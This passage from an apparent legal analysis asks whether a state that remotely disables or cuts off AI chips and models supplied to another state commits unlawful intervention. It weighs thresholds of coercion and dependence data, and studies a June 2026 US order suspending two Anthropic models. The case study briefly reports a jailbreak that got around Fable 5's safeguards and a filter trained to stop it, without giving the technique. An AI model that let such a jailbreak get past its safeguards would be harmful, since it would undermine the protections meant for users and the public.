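A can cut B off in stages, first refusing new orders, then withholding updates, then ending support (repairs, spare parts and help from engineers), and finally stopping the chips B already runs. In the table below, each row adds a stage to the ones above it. As before, B retires a fifth of its original chips from A each year and keeps replacing the other 5,000. The table also assumes that, without repairs, a tenth of the remaining chips from A break down in the first year.

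| What A does | Working chips the next day | Working chips after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses new sales | 50,000 | 41,000 |
| Also withholds updates | 50,000 | 41,000, with unrepaired security flaws |
| Also ends support | 50,000 | 37,400 |
| Also disables the installed chips | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Only the last stage affects B's services the next day. After each earlier stage, B has time to look for another supplier, move its most important work to its newest chips, and negotiate.

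### The case for a legal line at installed chips

When A refuses to sell or repair, it withholds goods and labour that B has no general right to receive. A disabling command, by contrast, stops B from using hardware it has bought and keeps on its own territory. A shopkeeper may refuse to serve a customer but may not break a kettle he has already sold her. The American measures that the Court declined in 1986 to treat as intervention were all refusals to give, buy or sell.

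State practice also supports distinguishing a refusal to sell chips from the remote disabling of chips already sold. Governments have openly restricted exports of strategic goods for generations. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) describe how COCOM, the committee through which Western states coordinated restrictions on technology for the Soviet bloc, restricted machines and blueprints. A government that refuses to sell chips can cite that history as evidence that other states tolerate such refusals, but there is no comparable record of states openly disabling equipment that their companies had sold abroad.

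Woodward and Rogoyski also distinguish between relying on a service run from abroad and having something a country can run itself. They are discussing AI models, but the distinction explains why governments buy chips instead of renting them. A remote off-switch removes much of the benefit of owning the chips, because an outsider still decides whether they work. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, describes remote disabling as "a whole new level of control" compared with cutting off supplies.

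Limits on a product after its sale are contentious even between companies and their customers. Vipra's *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* cites the law professors Aaron Perzanowski and Jason Schultz, who describe sellers using licences to justify deleting or controlling things that people thought they owned. A sale alone hardly implies that the seller's government may switch off the goods, though B may have separately agreed to an off-switch when it bought the chips.

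A rule that drew the line at installed equipment would also be easy to apply. State A could tell in advance whether a measure affected such equipment, even if it didn't know how many spare chips State B had.

### The case for treating every stage alike

An opponent could answer that the line depends too much on the method. At every stage A denies computing power to B, often for the same reason and through the same officials. Vipra describes hardware controls as "an extension of these export controls", and one common proposal is to disable chips smuggled into a country under an export ban. Doing so arguably just restores the result that a lawful refusal to sell should have produced. But that argument doesn't cover B's chips, because A allowed its firm to sell them.

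The opponent has a better argument in the F-35, an American fighter jet that many US allies fly. The US military has no switch for disabling the aircraft remotely, despite rumours that Kellerman recounts. But a former US defence official told the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman that the United States essentially controls the jets' "kill chain", because they need constant maintenance, software updates and intelligence data. Washington could therefore make an ally's aircraft much less useful without sending them any command. A chip designer could create the same weakness by making accelerators that need a new update every month.

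Treating every stage alike does not show whether the law should permit them all or forbid them all. A would argue that a shutdown is as lawful as an embargo, while B would argue that an embargo can be as coercive as a shutdown.

Drawing the line at installed equipment is the better way to decide whether A has acted against B. A's firm completed the sale when B paid and took delivery, so stopping the chips later is more than a refusal to trade. But that alone does not make the shutdown coercive. Disabling 500 chips for a weekend crosses the line but does very little harm. Ending support for a hospital system that cannot run without it may do serious harm, yet this test permits it. If coercion depends on the severity of the harm, B must also show how much it depended on A.

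### Measuring dependence

Milanovic's severity test takes account of dependence and vulnerability, but neither he nor any court has worked out how to measure dependence on computing hardware. The most useful facts are probably how much capacity B loses, which services need it, what B can use instead, and how long replacement takes.

**The share of capacity lost** is easy to calculate, but the harm can grow much faster than the share does. In the treaty shutdown, B used 30,000 chips to train its language model and 20,000 to run its tax office and hospitals. Suppose the hospitals need 6,000 of those 20,000 and the tax office the other 14,000. If A disabled 30,000 chips, B would lose 60 per cent of its capacity but could keep both services running by pausing the training. If A disabled 45,000, B would lose 90 per cent, and the remaining 5,000 chips would not be enough even for the hospitals.

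The services affected therefore matter more than the raw percentage. A court could ask what share of the computing B needs for essential services has been lost. That share is zero in the smaller shutdown and three-quarters in the larger one.

**Substitutes** are hard to assess from market figures alone. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes an AI hardware supply chain with several stages that cannot replace one another, including ASML's lithography machines, TSMC's factories in Taiwan and Nvidia's chips with their widely used software. Citing the OECD, it adds that overall market shares can understate dependence on one input that is hard to replace. B might be able to buy accelerators from a rival chipmaker but need months to rewrite its hospital software to run on them. A substitute also helps only if A cannot cut it off too. If B rented computing power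 from a cloud company headquartered in A, it would be just as exposed.

**Time to replace** depends on B's budget and on the supply of chips. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at three to five billion dollars. At that rate, 45,000 chips would cost B between $1.35 billion and $2.25 billion. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that chip production now limits how much new AI computing can be built, and that extra manufacturing capacity takes years to build. Even with the money, B might not be able to replace its chips quickly, because it would be placing a very large emergency order in a market that already cannot supply everyone.

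### Who has the chips and who runs them

Most countries have few good substitutes. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 per cent of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, leaving roughly 18 per cent for all other countries. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

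Suppliers are even more concentrated. Kellerman puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip design market at between 70 and 95 per cent. Epoch AI expects China's Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks the figure could be around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. A country that lost its American accelerators could not switch to a second supplier of similar size.

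*Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a census of public cloud computing that divided the world into a "Compute North" that can develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mainly run existing models, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. A severity test based on dependence might help the last group least, because a government that runs nothing on AI chips would lose nothing in a shutdown.

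Having a data centre at home does not always reduce a state's dependence on foreign companies. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated only 18 per cent of the projects, but these made up 48 per cent of total investment. Among projects that reportedly involved AI, the American share of investment was 56 per cent. The US government can claim authority over such companies because of their nationality, even when their machines are abroad. These figures are rough because the researchers relied on public reports up to the third quarter of 2024, used investment as a stand-in for computing power, and could not identify an operator for 53 per cent of the projects.

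Even rich governments that spend heavily on AI still depend on foreign hardware. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, but it still relies on American chips and has accepted American export conditions and limits on its co-operation with China. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each, but will import the accelerators.

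Farrell and Newman's theory of weaponised interdependence explains how this kind of concentration gives a government power. A state at the hub of an international network can cut others off (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through (the panopticon effect). The theory's original examples were financial messaging and the internet. Chips that report their location and respond to a remote command would give A both powers. Kellerman adds that the theory applies only where there is an imbalance, so A's leverage would shrink if B could buy equally good chips elsewhere.

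The theory can help B show that it was dependent, but it does not provide a legal test. It is about coercive power in a political sense, which includes financial sanctions and other measures that many governments consider lawful.

### Two shutdowns of the same size

Suppose A disables the 45,000 chips until B drops its rival supplier, and B refuses. In one version, B finds no replacements for 18 months. In the other, after two weeks it rents equivalent computing power from a company that A cannot control, at an assumed $2 per chip per hour. Until it has replacements, B assigns its remaining 5,000 chips to the hospitals. As in the earlier example, the tax software normally assesses 100,000 returns a day, and officials can assess 5,000 a day by hand.

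One chip running for a month is a chip-month. Over 18 months, B would normally have 900,000 of them.

| | No replacement for 18 months | Rented replacements after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-months lost | 810,000 | 22,500 |
| Share of the 18 months' computing | 90% | 2.5% |
| Tax returns waiting when the outage ends | About 52 million | About 1.3 million |
| Hospitals short of 1,000 chips | For 18 months | For two weeks |
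| Rent for the rest of the 18 months | None | About $1.15 billion |

The two shutdowns look identical on the first day, but B loses 36 times as much computing in the longer one as in the shorter one. The longer shutdown would meet even a high threshold of severity, because B could not assess most taxes for a year and a half and its hospitals would have to do some of their sorting by hand throughout.

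Technical progress would slightly reduce the harm to B. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. By the end of the 18 months, a training run that would once have taken 300 days on B's 5,000 remaining chips might take about 63. But the hospitals would be using those chips, and B's competitors would have the same algorithms and far more hardware.

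The short version is much closer to the threshold for coercion. If officials worked through the 1.3 million returns by hand while the software kept up with new ones, they would need about nine months. The rent is roughly $790 million a year, which is about 4 per cent of a national budget of $20 billion but only 0.2 per cent of one of $400 billion. This is an expensive nuisance for the richer country, but probably not severe enough to be coercive. The rent alone might force the poorer country to cut other services, so the answer there is less clear.

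The date at which a court judges severity also matters. If B had already reserved replacement computing when A made its threat, the threat put little pressure on B. If B found replacement computing only because another customer happened to cancel an order after the shutdown, the threat was as serious when A made it as it would have been in the case of a long outage. A should not benefit from B's luck, so it is fairer to judge severity by what both governments could reasonably have expected when A made the threat.

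Renting replacement chips reduces the harm of a cutoff because the tax office can operate again. The harm is no smaller when people are willing to live without a working tax office or hospital software, even if the government never gives in.

Dependence matters mainly under the severity threshold. Under the rights threshold, how quickly B recovered would affect only its compensation.

The severity threshold will usually give the same result as a rule that distinguishes installed equipment from future sales, also because of the time available to replace the hardware. Stopping sales eventually deprives B of the same 45,000 chips, but B has five years to find other suppliers and rewrite its software. If no other supplier existed and none was likely to emerge, the extra time would help B much less, and stopping sales would start to resemble a slow shutdown.

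### The International Law Commission on economic pressure

The International Law Commission has said that economic pressure can amount to coercion, although in a different context. Under Article 18 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state that coerces another into breaking an obligation to a third state is responsible to that third state. The Commission accepts in its commentary that "serious economic pressure" could be enough, but only if it leaves the coerced state without "any possibility of conforming with the obligation breached". Pressure that only makes it harder or more expensive to comply is not enough.

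Suppose the rival supplier comes from State C, and B has promised C by treaty to treat its companies fairly in public contracts. A disables the chips, B cancels the rival's contract, and C complains that B has broken the treaty. A would probably not be responsible to C under Article 18, even in the 18-month version, because B could have kept the contract, left most taxes unassessed and put up with the damage. C's case against A would be stronger if B had promised to send C flood warnings that only the disabled chips could calculate, and A had shut them down to stop the warnings.

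The Commission had a good reason to set such a strict standard. Coercion of this kind usually excuses B for breaking its promise to C, so a loose definition would let governments escape their treaties by complaining of pressure. That reason usually doesn't apply to intervention, because there is usually no third state in C's position. The rule against intervention also protects choices that "must remain free", in the words of the Nicaragua judgment, and a state's choice can stop being free long before the state becomes unable to refuse a demand. Applied to intervention, the Commission's standard would have cleared Qatar's neighbours of coercion simply because Qatar held out.

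The remark still helps B, because it accepts that economic pressure can in principle be coercive, 15 years after the Court rejected Nicaragua's economic complaint. But it appears in an expert commentary on another rule, and the Commission does not say there that economic pressure would itself be unlawful. It expressly says that coercion under Article 18 can be lawful.

### Objections to a test based on dependence

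B's choice of supplier gives A no right to exploit B's dependence. A will point out that nobody forced B to buy nine-tenths of its accelerators from one country, and that B may have saved money by doing so. This argument has some force if B had several good options and ignored them. But with one company holding most of the market, many buyers have no real alternative for their most demanding work. Choosing a supplier is also different from agreeing to let the supplier's government dictate policy. B's choice might reasonably reduce its compensation if it ignored inexpensive precautions.

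Another objection is that every trading country depends on others, so the test would make ordinary trade disputes unlawful. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* notes that not even the United States controls everything that goes into advanced AI. American chip designers rely on Asian factories, which rely on foreign machines.

Under a severity test, though, dependence alone is not coercion. The test considers how much harm one cutoff would do and how quickly the target could recover, and countries differ a lot on both. Epoch AI, for example, estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in the semiconductor supply chain as the United States. Mutual dependence may also make each side less vulnerable. If A needs a mineral that only B exports, B can credibly threaten to stop selling it, which weakens A's threat to cut B off. The test could also protect powerful countries. The United States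 might complain, for instance, if the government of a small country disabled the only machines that can make advanced chips.

The hardest objection to answer is that a test based on dependence gives more protection to governments that prepared badly, much as a test based on success would penalise resilient ones. If State D had a reserve of chips from other makers and lost just two hours of service to the same command, only State B could call the shutdown severe. The test is also less predictable for State A, which may not know what chips either country has in reserve.

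Part of the reply is that a legal claim is a poor reason to stay vulnerable. No sensible government would give up 18 months of tax assessment to improve its position in a lawsuit it might never be able to bring. Governments also prepare for cutoffs whether or not they are lawful. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States kept the ability to deny GPS signals to others, and that this possibility alone helped lead Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. In AI, CNAS (2026) describes similar foreign fears of American "kill switches", which may be overblown but still lead governments to seek more control over their sensitive data.

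Countries are also often poorly prepared because they are poor. Woodward and Rogoyski think countries that start with little capacity cannot realistically train the most advanced models, but could afford to run existing ones for essential services on computers they control, for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. On their figures for a large cluster, the 1,000 chips that B's hospitals lacked would have cost $30 million to $50 million. If B is rich, a court could fairly expect it to have bought them from another maker, and give less weight to harm that those chips would have prevented, though it could not expect a country of any size to keep 45,000 accelerators in reserve.

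D's best claim is a breach of sovereignty, which does not require it to prove dependence. However, some governments find a breach only where the effects are significant, and two hours of disruption may be too little to meet that standard.

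## States and scholars who draw the rule differently

Milanovic's two models, like most government statements on cyber operations, start from the Nicaragua judgment, which made coercion a condition of unlawful intervention. Some scholars think the International Court of Justice was wrong to require coercion, and China often complains of intervention without explaining what the coercion was. Others would limit the rule to force and support for rebels. The choice of reading could decide whether the rule covers the shutdown of State B's chips.

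### The argument from drafting history

The Court called coercion the very essence of prohibited intervention. Critics who have studied the negotiating records say that states never saw it that way. They cite the drafting of the three inter-American treaties that first codified the rule and the talks behind the two most influential UN declarations on it. They also find no support in that history for the definitions of coercion that some governments and scholars have recently adopted, especially for cyber operations.

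The wording of the Montevideo Convention of 1933 gives some support to the view that intervention can be unlawful without coercion. Its article on intervention does not mention coercion, but another article bars states from recognising advantages obtained by force or by any other "effective coercive measure". The drafters evidently knew the idea and did not use it to limit the main rule. According to Seppänen and Smith, Western states brought coercion into the modern rule to restrain the broader version that countries of the Global South were advocating.

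History does not settle what the law is now, because customary law changes when states change their practice and their view of what the law requires. Even the critics accept that states and scholars have adopted the Court's description without question. If governments have treated coercion as essential since 1986, they may have made it so, whatever the delegates at Montevideo thought.

The critics would keep a coercion test, with a "unified threshold of coercion" for intervention with or without force. An act would be coercive if it put a state under pressure comparable in scale and effects to a breach of the ban on threatening or using force. Germany also compares scale and effects, but it compares cyber measures with other kinds of coercion, which is a less demanding test.

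Under the unified threshold, B would have a good case if the shutdown left most of its taxes unassessed and its hospitals short of computing for 18 months, because an air raid that destroyed the same 45,000 chips would put it under similar pressure. The comparison would be much weaker if B rented replacements after two weeks, and disabling 500 chips for a weekend would fall far short of the threshold.

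The proposal could therefore protect B less than New Zealand's position, for example, under which a significant loss of function in a healthcare system can count without any comparison with force. The proposal might not even cover a foreign agency secretly changing an election result, since nobody is hurt and nothing breaks. The worst shutdowns might already be unlawful as uses of force. The second edition of the Tallinn Manual treats a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that counts as one.

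The threshold helps B in one respect, because it does not exclude economic pressure. If nobody else could supply accelerators, even a halt in sales might eventually meet it. The threshold is also less definite than it looks. Many lawyers would call a single missile fired at an empty warehouse a use of force, and by that comparison a fairly small shutdown could be coercive.

### Consent instead of coercion

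Webb (2022), in *The Meaning and Significance in International Law of Non-Inter(ference/vention)*, a thesis at the University of Kent, concludes that the law does not distinguish "interference" from "intervention" and that lack of consent makes either unlawful. Coercion still matters, because a state that gives in to it has not really consented, but it is only one way of acting without consent. Webb reached these conclusions after examining treaties registered with the United Nations, the Friendly Relations Declaration, general principles of law, decisions of the International Court of Justice and the writings of British international lawyers.

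The Nicaragua judgment is the obvious objection to Webb's view. Webb answers that the Court defined the rule only where it overlaps with the ban on force, and that other examples in the judgment fit consent better than coercion. The first point is hard to reconcile with the Court's finding that funding the contras was intervention but not in itself a use of force. Webb also reads British records on the Friendly Relations Declaration as showing that the United Kingdom thought the prohibition covered more than coercion. If so, the British government has since narrowed its view.

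Mingashang cites the Belgian lawyer Henri Rolin, who commented in 1952 that interference in a state's essentially domestic matters can be unlawful even if it is not dictatorial. The Lieber Institute's *Rethinking Coercion in Cyberspace* argues that the coercion standard is losing its relevance online because states can do harm without meeting it.

Under a consent test, the silent shutdown is clearly intervention, because A stopped B's machines on B's territory without B's permission. B would not have to find a hidden demand, prove what A intended, or show that it had lost control of its tax policy. Even disabling the 500 chips for a weekend would count as intervention.

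The consent test is much harder to apply to other things governments do. B did not consent to A's tariffs, to a critical speech by A's foreign minister, or to the sales stop. If all of these are unlawful, the test outlaws a good deal of ordinary diplomacy and trade. To avoid that, its supporters would have to specify which acts need B's consent. The natural answer is acts on B's territory or in the running of its government, but that is very close to the rule on sovereignty, and the United Kingdom does not accept that such a rule applies to remote operations. The consent test is also a minority view. Milanovic's *Revisiting Coercion as an Element of Prohibited Intervention in International Law* notes widespread agreement that intervention must be coercive.

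Consent still matters on the usual reading, because a state can agree to an act that would otherwise be intervention. A would look in B's purchase contracts for a clause accepting remote control. But a clause that lets the manufacturer disable stolen or unpaid-for chips would hardly show that B had agreed to a shutdown ordered by A's government in a dispute about suppliers.

Mingashang asks whether consent is valid if a state was in no position to refuse. One company holds most of the market for AI chips, so B might have accepted an off-switch clause because nobody would sell it comparable chips without one. A court that ignored the clause would be protecting B from the consequences of a deal it made, but if courts always enforced such clauses, the dominant supplier's government could use them to exempt itself from the rule against intervention.

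### China's wider use of the rule

Chinese officials use the language of intervention even for conduct that is plainly not coercive. Seppänen and Smith give the example of a British visa scheme. In February 2022 the United Kingdom announced that it would make it easier for more people from Hong Kong to live and work in Britain. It demanded nothing from China and made no threats, but the Chinese embassy in London replied that the policy grossly interfered in China's internal affairs and seriously contravened international law.

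China's history helps explain its broad view of intervention. In the nineteenth century, foreign states and their companies dictated Chinese policy on matters such as railways, telegraphs and the opium trade. Chinese governments responded by claiming sovereignty over one area after another, including "road sovereignty" over transport and, in a 2010 white paper, "internet sovereignty". In 2019 China told a UN working group on information security that intervention includes actions that undermine the political, economic and social stability of other states. A silent shutdown of B's tax office would easily fit that description, even without proof of a demand.

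In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips made with American tools, the most important early case of American restrictions on technology. Seppänen and Smith report that China brought a dispute at the World Trade Organization and made no reference to intervention. In a 2016 declaration with Russia, China had condemned states that apply their own laws abroad, contrary to international law, as violating non-intervention. It could have said the same of the chip rules, which reach factories in third countries because of the tools they use. China also did not invoke non-intervention in 2019, when the US Treasury labelled it a currency manipulator and the Chinese central bank complained of "unilateralism and protectionism".

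China may have seen the WTO as more useful because its members have accepted binding rules on trade. Seppänen and Smith also observe that Chinese protests about interference usually concern what the government calls its core interests, such as Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang. Either way, the episode is poor evidence that China regards a sales stop as intervention. It is also of little use for judging China's position on installed chips. China took its complaint about alleged backdoors in those to Nvidia itself.

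China has not held itself to the standard it applies to others. When the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the Peace Prize to the Chinese writer Liu Xiaobo in 2010, China called the award interference in its "judicial sovereignty". It then imposed new health and veterinary controls on Norwegian salmon, whose share of the Chinese market fell from over 80 per cent to 25 per cent. It later pressured Lithuania by removing the country from a customs list, which kept Lithuanian goods out of Chinese ports. China might defend the salmon controls as countermeasures, but only if the award broke international law. Intervention is unlawful only if it is coercive, and it is very hard to see how a prize could coerce anyone.

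Seppänen and Smith call China's doctrine of non-intervention "agent-relative", because the same conduct may be lawful or unlawful depending on the states involved, the circumstances and the aim. They add that one could list similar American inconsistencies. The Chinese doctrine is still hard to reconcile with existing law, under which an act's lawfulness does not depend on which state commits it. If a command to disable 45,000 chips is intervention when a Western power sends it, it must also be intervention when China sends it and the chips run a smaller country's hospitals.

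The doctrine leaves room for disagreement partly because whether an act is coercive depends on the baseline used to judge it. Seppänen and Smith draw on the philosopher Robert Nozick, for whom a threat makes someone worse off than some baseline. In Nozick's example, a slave who is beaten every day is told that he will not be beaten today if he obeys. This is an offer compared with his usual day, but a threat compared with the life he is entitled to. The same problem arises if A has let B's chip licences lapse every January for years and restored them each time B made a concession. A is offering to help if the baseline is what normally happens, but is threatening B every year if the baseline is a working computer that B has paid for.

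Seppänen and Smith argue that a court cannot recognise coercion without first deciding how much freedom the target ought to have, the same question that the reserved domain is supposed to settle. They suspect that coercion and the reserved domain are really one element. International law has no general account of that freedom, so each government tends to supply its own. They expect Western governments to be tempted by the Chinese approach too, since covert influence on elections is often hard to describe as coercive in the narrow sense. A Western government that dropped the coercion requirement for elections would have to explain why another country could not drop it for export controls.

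### Force and support for rebels only

On a minimalist reading, the rule covers only armed intervention and support for armed groups. This fairly describes what the International Court of Justice has condemned. Mingashang, who does not take the minimalist view, finds that states consistently accept two kinds of conduct as intervention: the threat or use of armed force, and encouraging non-state groups to act unlawfully against another state or letting them operate from one's territory. States do not consistently accept economic measures as intervention. In 1993 the UN Secretary-General also reported no clear consensus on when coercive economic measures are improper.

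None of the four versions of B's case would be intervention on this reading. A could threaten all 45,000 chips, disable them in silence, enforce the treaty or stop sales, and B would have to rely on sovereignty, a trade agreement or some other rule. There might be an exception if A destroyed the chips in a way that amounted to a use of force. The case is harder if B's army uses 2,000 of the chips to analyse drone footage and A disables them while rebels are advancing on the capital. A has sent the rebels no money or weapons, but it has helped them as surely as if it had.

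Seppänen and Smith share the objection of Caroline Krass, the former Pentagon lawyer, that a rule centred on force would be redundant alongside the ban on force. It would still prohibit funding rebels, but that is a small role for a principle that states invoke so often. Seppänen and Smith also cite the Court's 2005 judgment in Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Uganda as showing that the rule is not limited to violence. Minimalists can reply that this case also concerned support for rebels.

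Government statements since then are a bigger problem for the minimalist. Many states have now said that cyber operations against elections, hospitals or public finances can be intervention, without mentioning troops or rebels. The minimalist can reply that these statements concern hypothetical cases, and that states rarely accuse one another of breaking this particular rule when a real operation comes to light. That is a reason to be careful about details such as how severe an outage must be, but not a good reason to ignore what so many governments say the law is. For the sales stop, where practice is much closer to the minimalist view, the minimalist reading gives a result most governments would accept.

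### The International Law Commission's proposed study

The International Law Commission is the body best placed to resolve these disagreements, but it has not started. Mingashang's proposal appeared as an annex to the Commission's 2025 report and was addressed to the working group that plans its long-term programme, a list of subjects for possible future study. Under the proposal, the Commission would define intervention, coercion and the reserved domain, and decide which kinds of measure the rule covers, including new ones such as actions in cyberspace.

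The proposal would also consider actors other than states. Mingashang argues that multinational corporations and international financial institutions can redirect large parts of a country's domestic policy through conditions that are "veiled measures of coercion". The examples in the notes are mostly conditions on International Monetary Fund and World Bank loans. Treating such conditions as coercion would reopen a question that the Court decided in the donor's favour in the Nicaragua judgment, where it found nothing unlawful in the United States ending aid that it had made conditional on Nicaragua's conduct.

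Extending the rule to companies could change B's position considerably. At present, if the chip designer disables B's accelerators on its own initiative to win a contract dispute, B has no claim of intervention against A. Bayer (2025), in *From Non-Intervention to Positive Obligations*, sees the same difficulty in political interference by powerful private actors, because international law concentrates on the conduct of states. But the proposal to extend the rule leaves unclear when a condition becomes coercive. A manufacturer that sells chips cheaply on condition that B buys nothing from its rival imposes a condition on B's policy, but almost any exclusive supply contract does the same.

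Mingashang also thinks the Commission could examine coercion in the making of treaties as a further form of intervention. In the treaty shutdown, suppose B accepted the limit on training only because A had threatened to disable its chips. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by the unlawful threat or use of force, but the Convention has no equivalent provision for economic pressure. B might therefore be bound by a promise that A had extracted through unlawful intervention, and A could then rely on that promise to defend a later shutdown.

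Non-intervention was not among the topics the International Law Commission considered in 2026, according to its *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)* (2026). The Commission added a new subject to its active programme, the obligations that states owe to the international community as a whole, and put the right to regulate in investment law on its long-term list. Its current work on due diligence and compensation may help with related questions, such as what B must do to keep a dangerous model from criminals and what A would owe for the damage to B's hospitals.

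The International Law Commission's next session opens in April 2027. Elections to the Commission are due that year, so different members may decide whether to begin the work. The work would also be slow. The Commission finished its conclusions on general principles of law in 2026 after eight years, and its articles on the immunity of state officials after nineteen.

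## The June 2026 US order that cut off two AI models

The closest real event to State A's shutdown of State B's chips involved AI models instead of hardware. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the newest models of the American company Anthropic. Within hours Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The department lifted the controls 18 days later.

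### The order and its withdrawal

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. They shared an underlying system, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for finding and fixing software flaws.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order in a letter to Anthropic. The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg saw a copy, and its report appears in News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before supplying either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The ban also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to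 suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. Washington time. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off Americans too. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick cited national security without giving details. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, later gave the government's side, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls as a last resort when it refused.

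Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It called the order a misunderstanding. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. The company still trained a new filter that stops the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

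On 26 June Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. These were more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all based in the United States, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

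Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the jailbreak, and the government has not published its evidence. But their dispute matters little for the rule against intervention, because nothing in either account suggests that US officials wanted another country to change its policy. Even if the officials exaggerated the danger, they were worried about what people could do with the model.

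### Which state could complain, and of what

The order is an act of the United States. Lutnick required Anthropic to cut off foreigners, so the US government could not describe their loss of access as a company's private decision. Anthropic went further than he required when it also cut off Americans.

A government that wanted to complain would first have to identify a decision of its own that the order affected. The strongest candidates are decisions about cyber defence. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports that before the order, Anthropic had given organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in health care, power and water, access to Mythos so that they could scan their systems for weaknesses. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing this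 access weakened allies' cyber capabilities. How a country protects its hospitals and power grid is its own affair, so some governments could probably satisfy the first element of the Nicaragua test. A government could not satisfy it merely by showing that a law firm in its country had lost an AI research tool.

Coercion is much harder to show. The letter's known terms mention no state, and Washington's only known demands were on Anthropic. Harvard Law Review notes that Lutnick relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. That suggests which governments he feared, but keeping a product away from a rival's spies doesn't require the rival to do anything. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez 2026) describes the order as a general withdrawal from foreign markets, not a shutdown aimed at one country.

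The other possible argument is that the order deprived a foreign government of control over its own policy. American officials knew that foreign users would lose the models, because the order required it. But under a test of intent, a complaining government would also have to show that those officials meant to deprive it of control over some policy, or knew that they would. Neither seems likely here. Mythos 5 was three days old, so no ministry could have rebuilt an essential service around it. Customers could use Anthropic's older models or those of other companies, and the cutoff lasted less than three weeks.

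### A service ended, but the hardware kept running

The order stopped access to models on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. It did not disable anyone's chips.

Suppose State B had used Fable 5 over the internet to triage hospital patients. On the evening of 12 June the service would have failed as suddenly as in the silent shutdown, and nurses would have gone back to triaging by hand. But B would still have had its 50,000 accelerators, and could have loaded an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, onto a few thousand of them. The replacement might have taken weeks to adapt and test, and might have been worse. A command that disabled 45,000 of the accelerators would also have removed most of the hardware B could have used to recover.

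Legally, the United States stopped supplying a service, which a state may normally do unless it has promised otherwise. A sovereignty claim would also be weak, since no machine on foreign soil stopped working. Under the severity threshold, though, closing an account could be as serious as disabling a data centre if a country had run its tax office on a foreign model for five years.

The order's legality under US law is a separate question. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The customer has a serious case, because the department had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that using cloud software from abroad is not an export. But a court could strike down the order on that ground without finding that the United States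 had wronged another state, and an order that Congress clearly authorised could still be unlawful intervention.

### Facts that would change the answer

Small changes to the order would give a foreign government a much better claim. Each row below changes one thing.

| Changed fact | What it would supply | Effect on a claim of intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Lutnick offers to restore a country's access if it repeals its AI law | A demand on a protected matter | Extortion, if the loss is severe or breaches the country's rights |
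| Official papers show that the aim was to stop one country's tax or health system | Intent to take control | Strong, if the service actually fails or was about to |
| The order makes a manufacturer disable chips already installed abroad | An act against equipment in another state | Stronger, but still needs a demand or an intended loss of control |
| A country has depended on the model for years and has no substitute | Severe harm | Helps only together with a demand or intent |
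| The United States has promised by treaty to keep the service running | A broken obligation | The cutoff is unlawful anyway, unless an exception applies, and may be coercive if tied to a demand |

The first change is plausible. Nine days before the order, the European Commission had proposed a law that would keep American companies out of some public contracts for cloud services. Ten months earlier, President Trump had threatened to restrict chip exports to countries whose digital rules he disliked. If Lutnick had told European governments on 13 June that their access would return once they dropped the proposal, he would have made the demand and linked the harm to it. Those governments would still have had to show that losing two new models was serious enough.

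There is no public evidence of any such message. The breadth of the order also counts against the idea, because a government trying to pressure Brussels would have had little reason to bar Japanese and Canadian users too.

### The G7 and "trusted partners"

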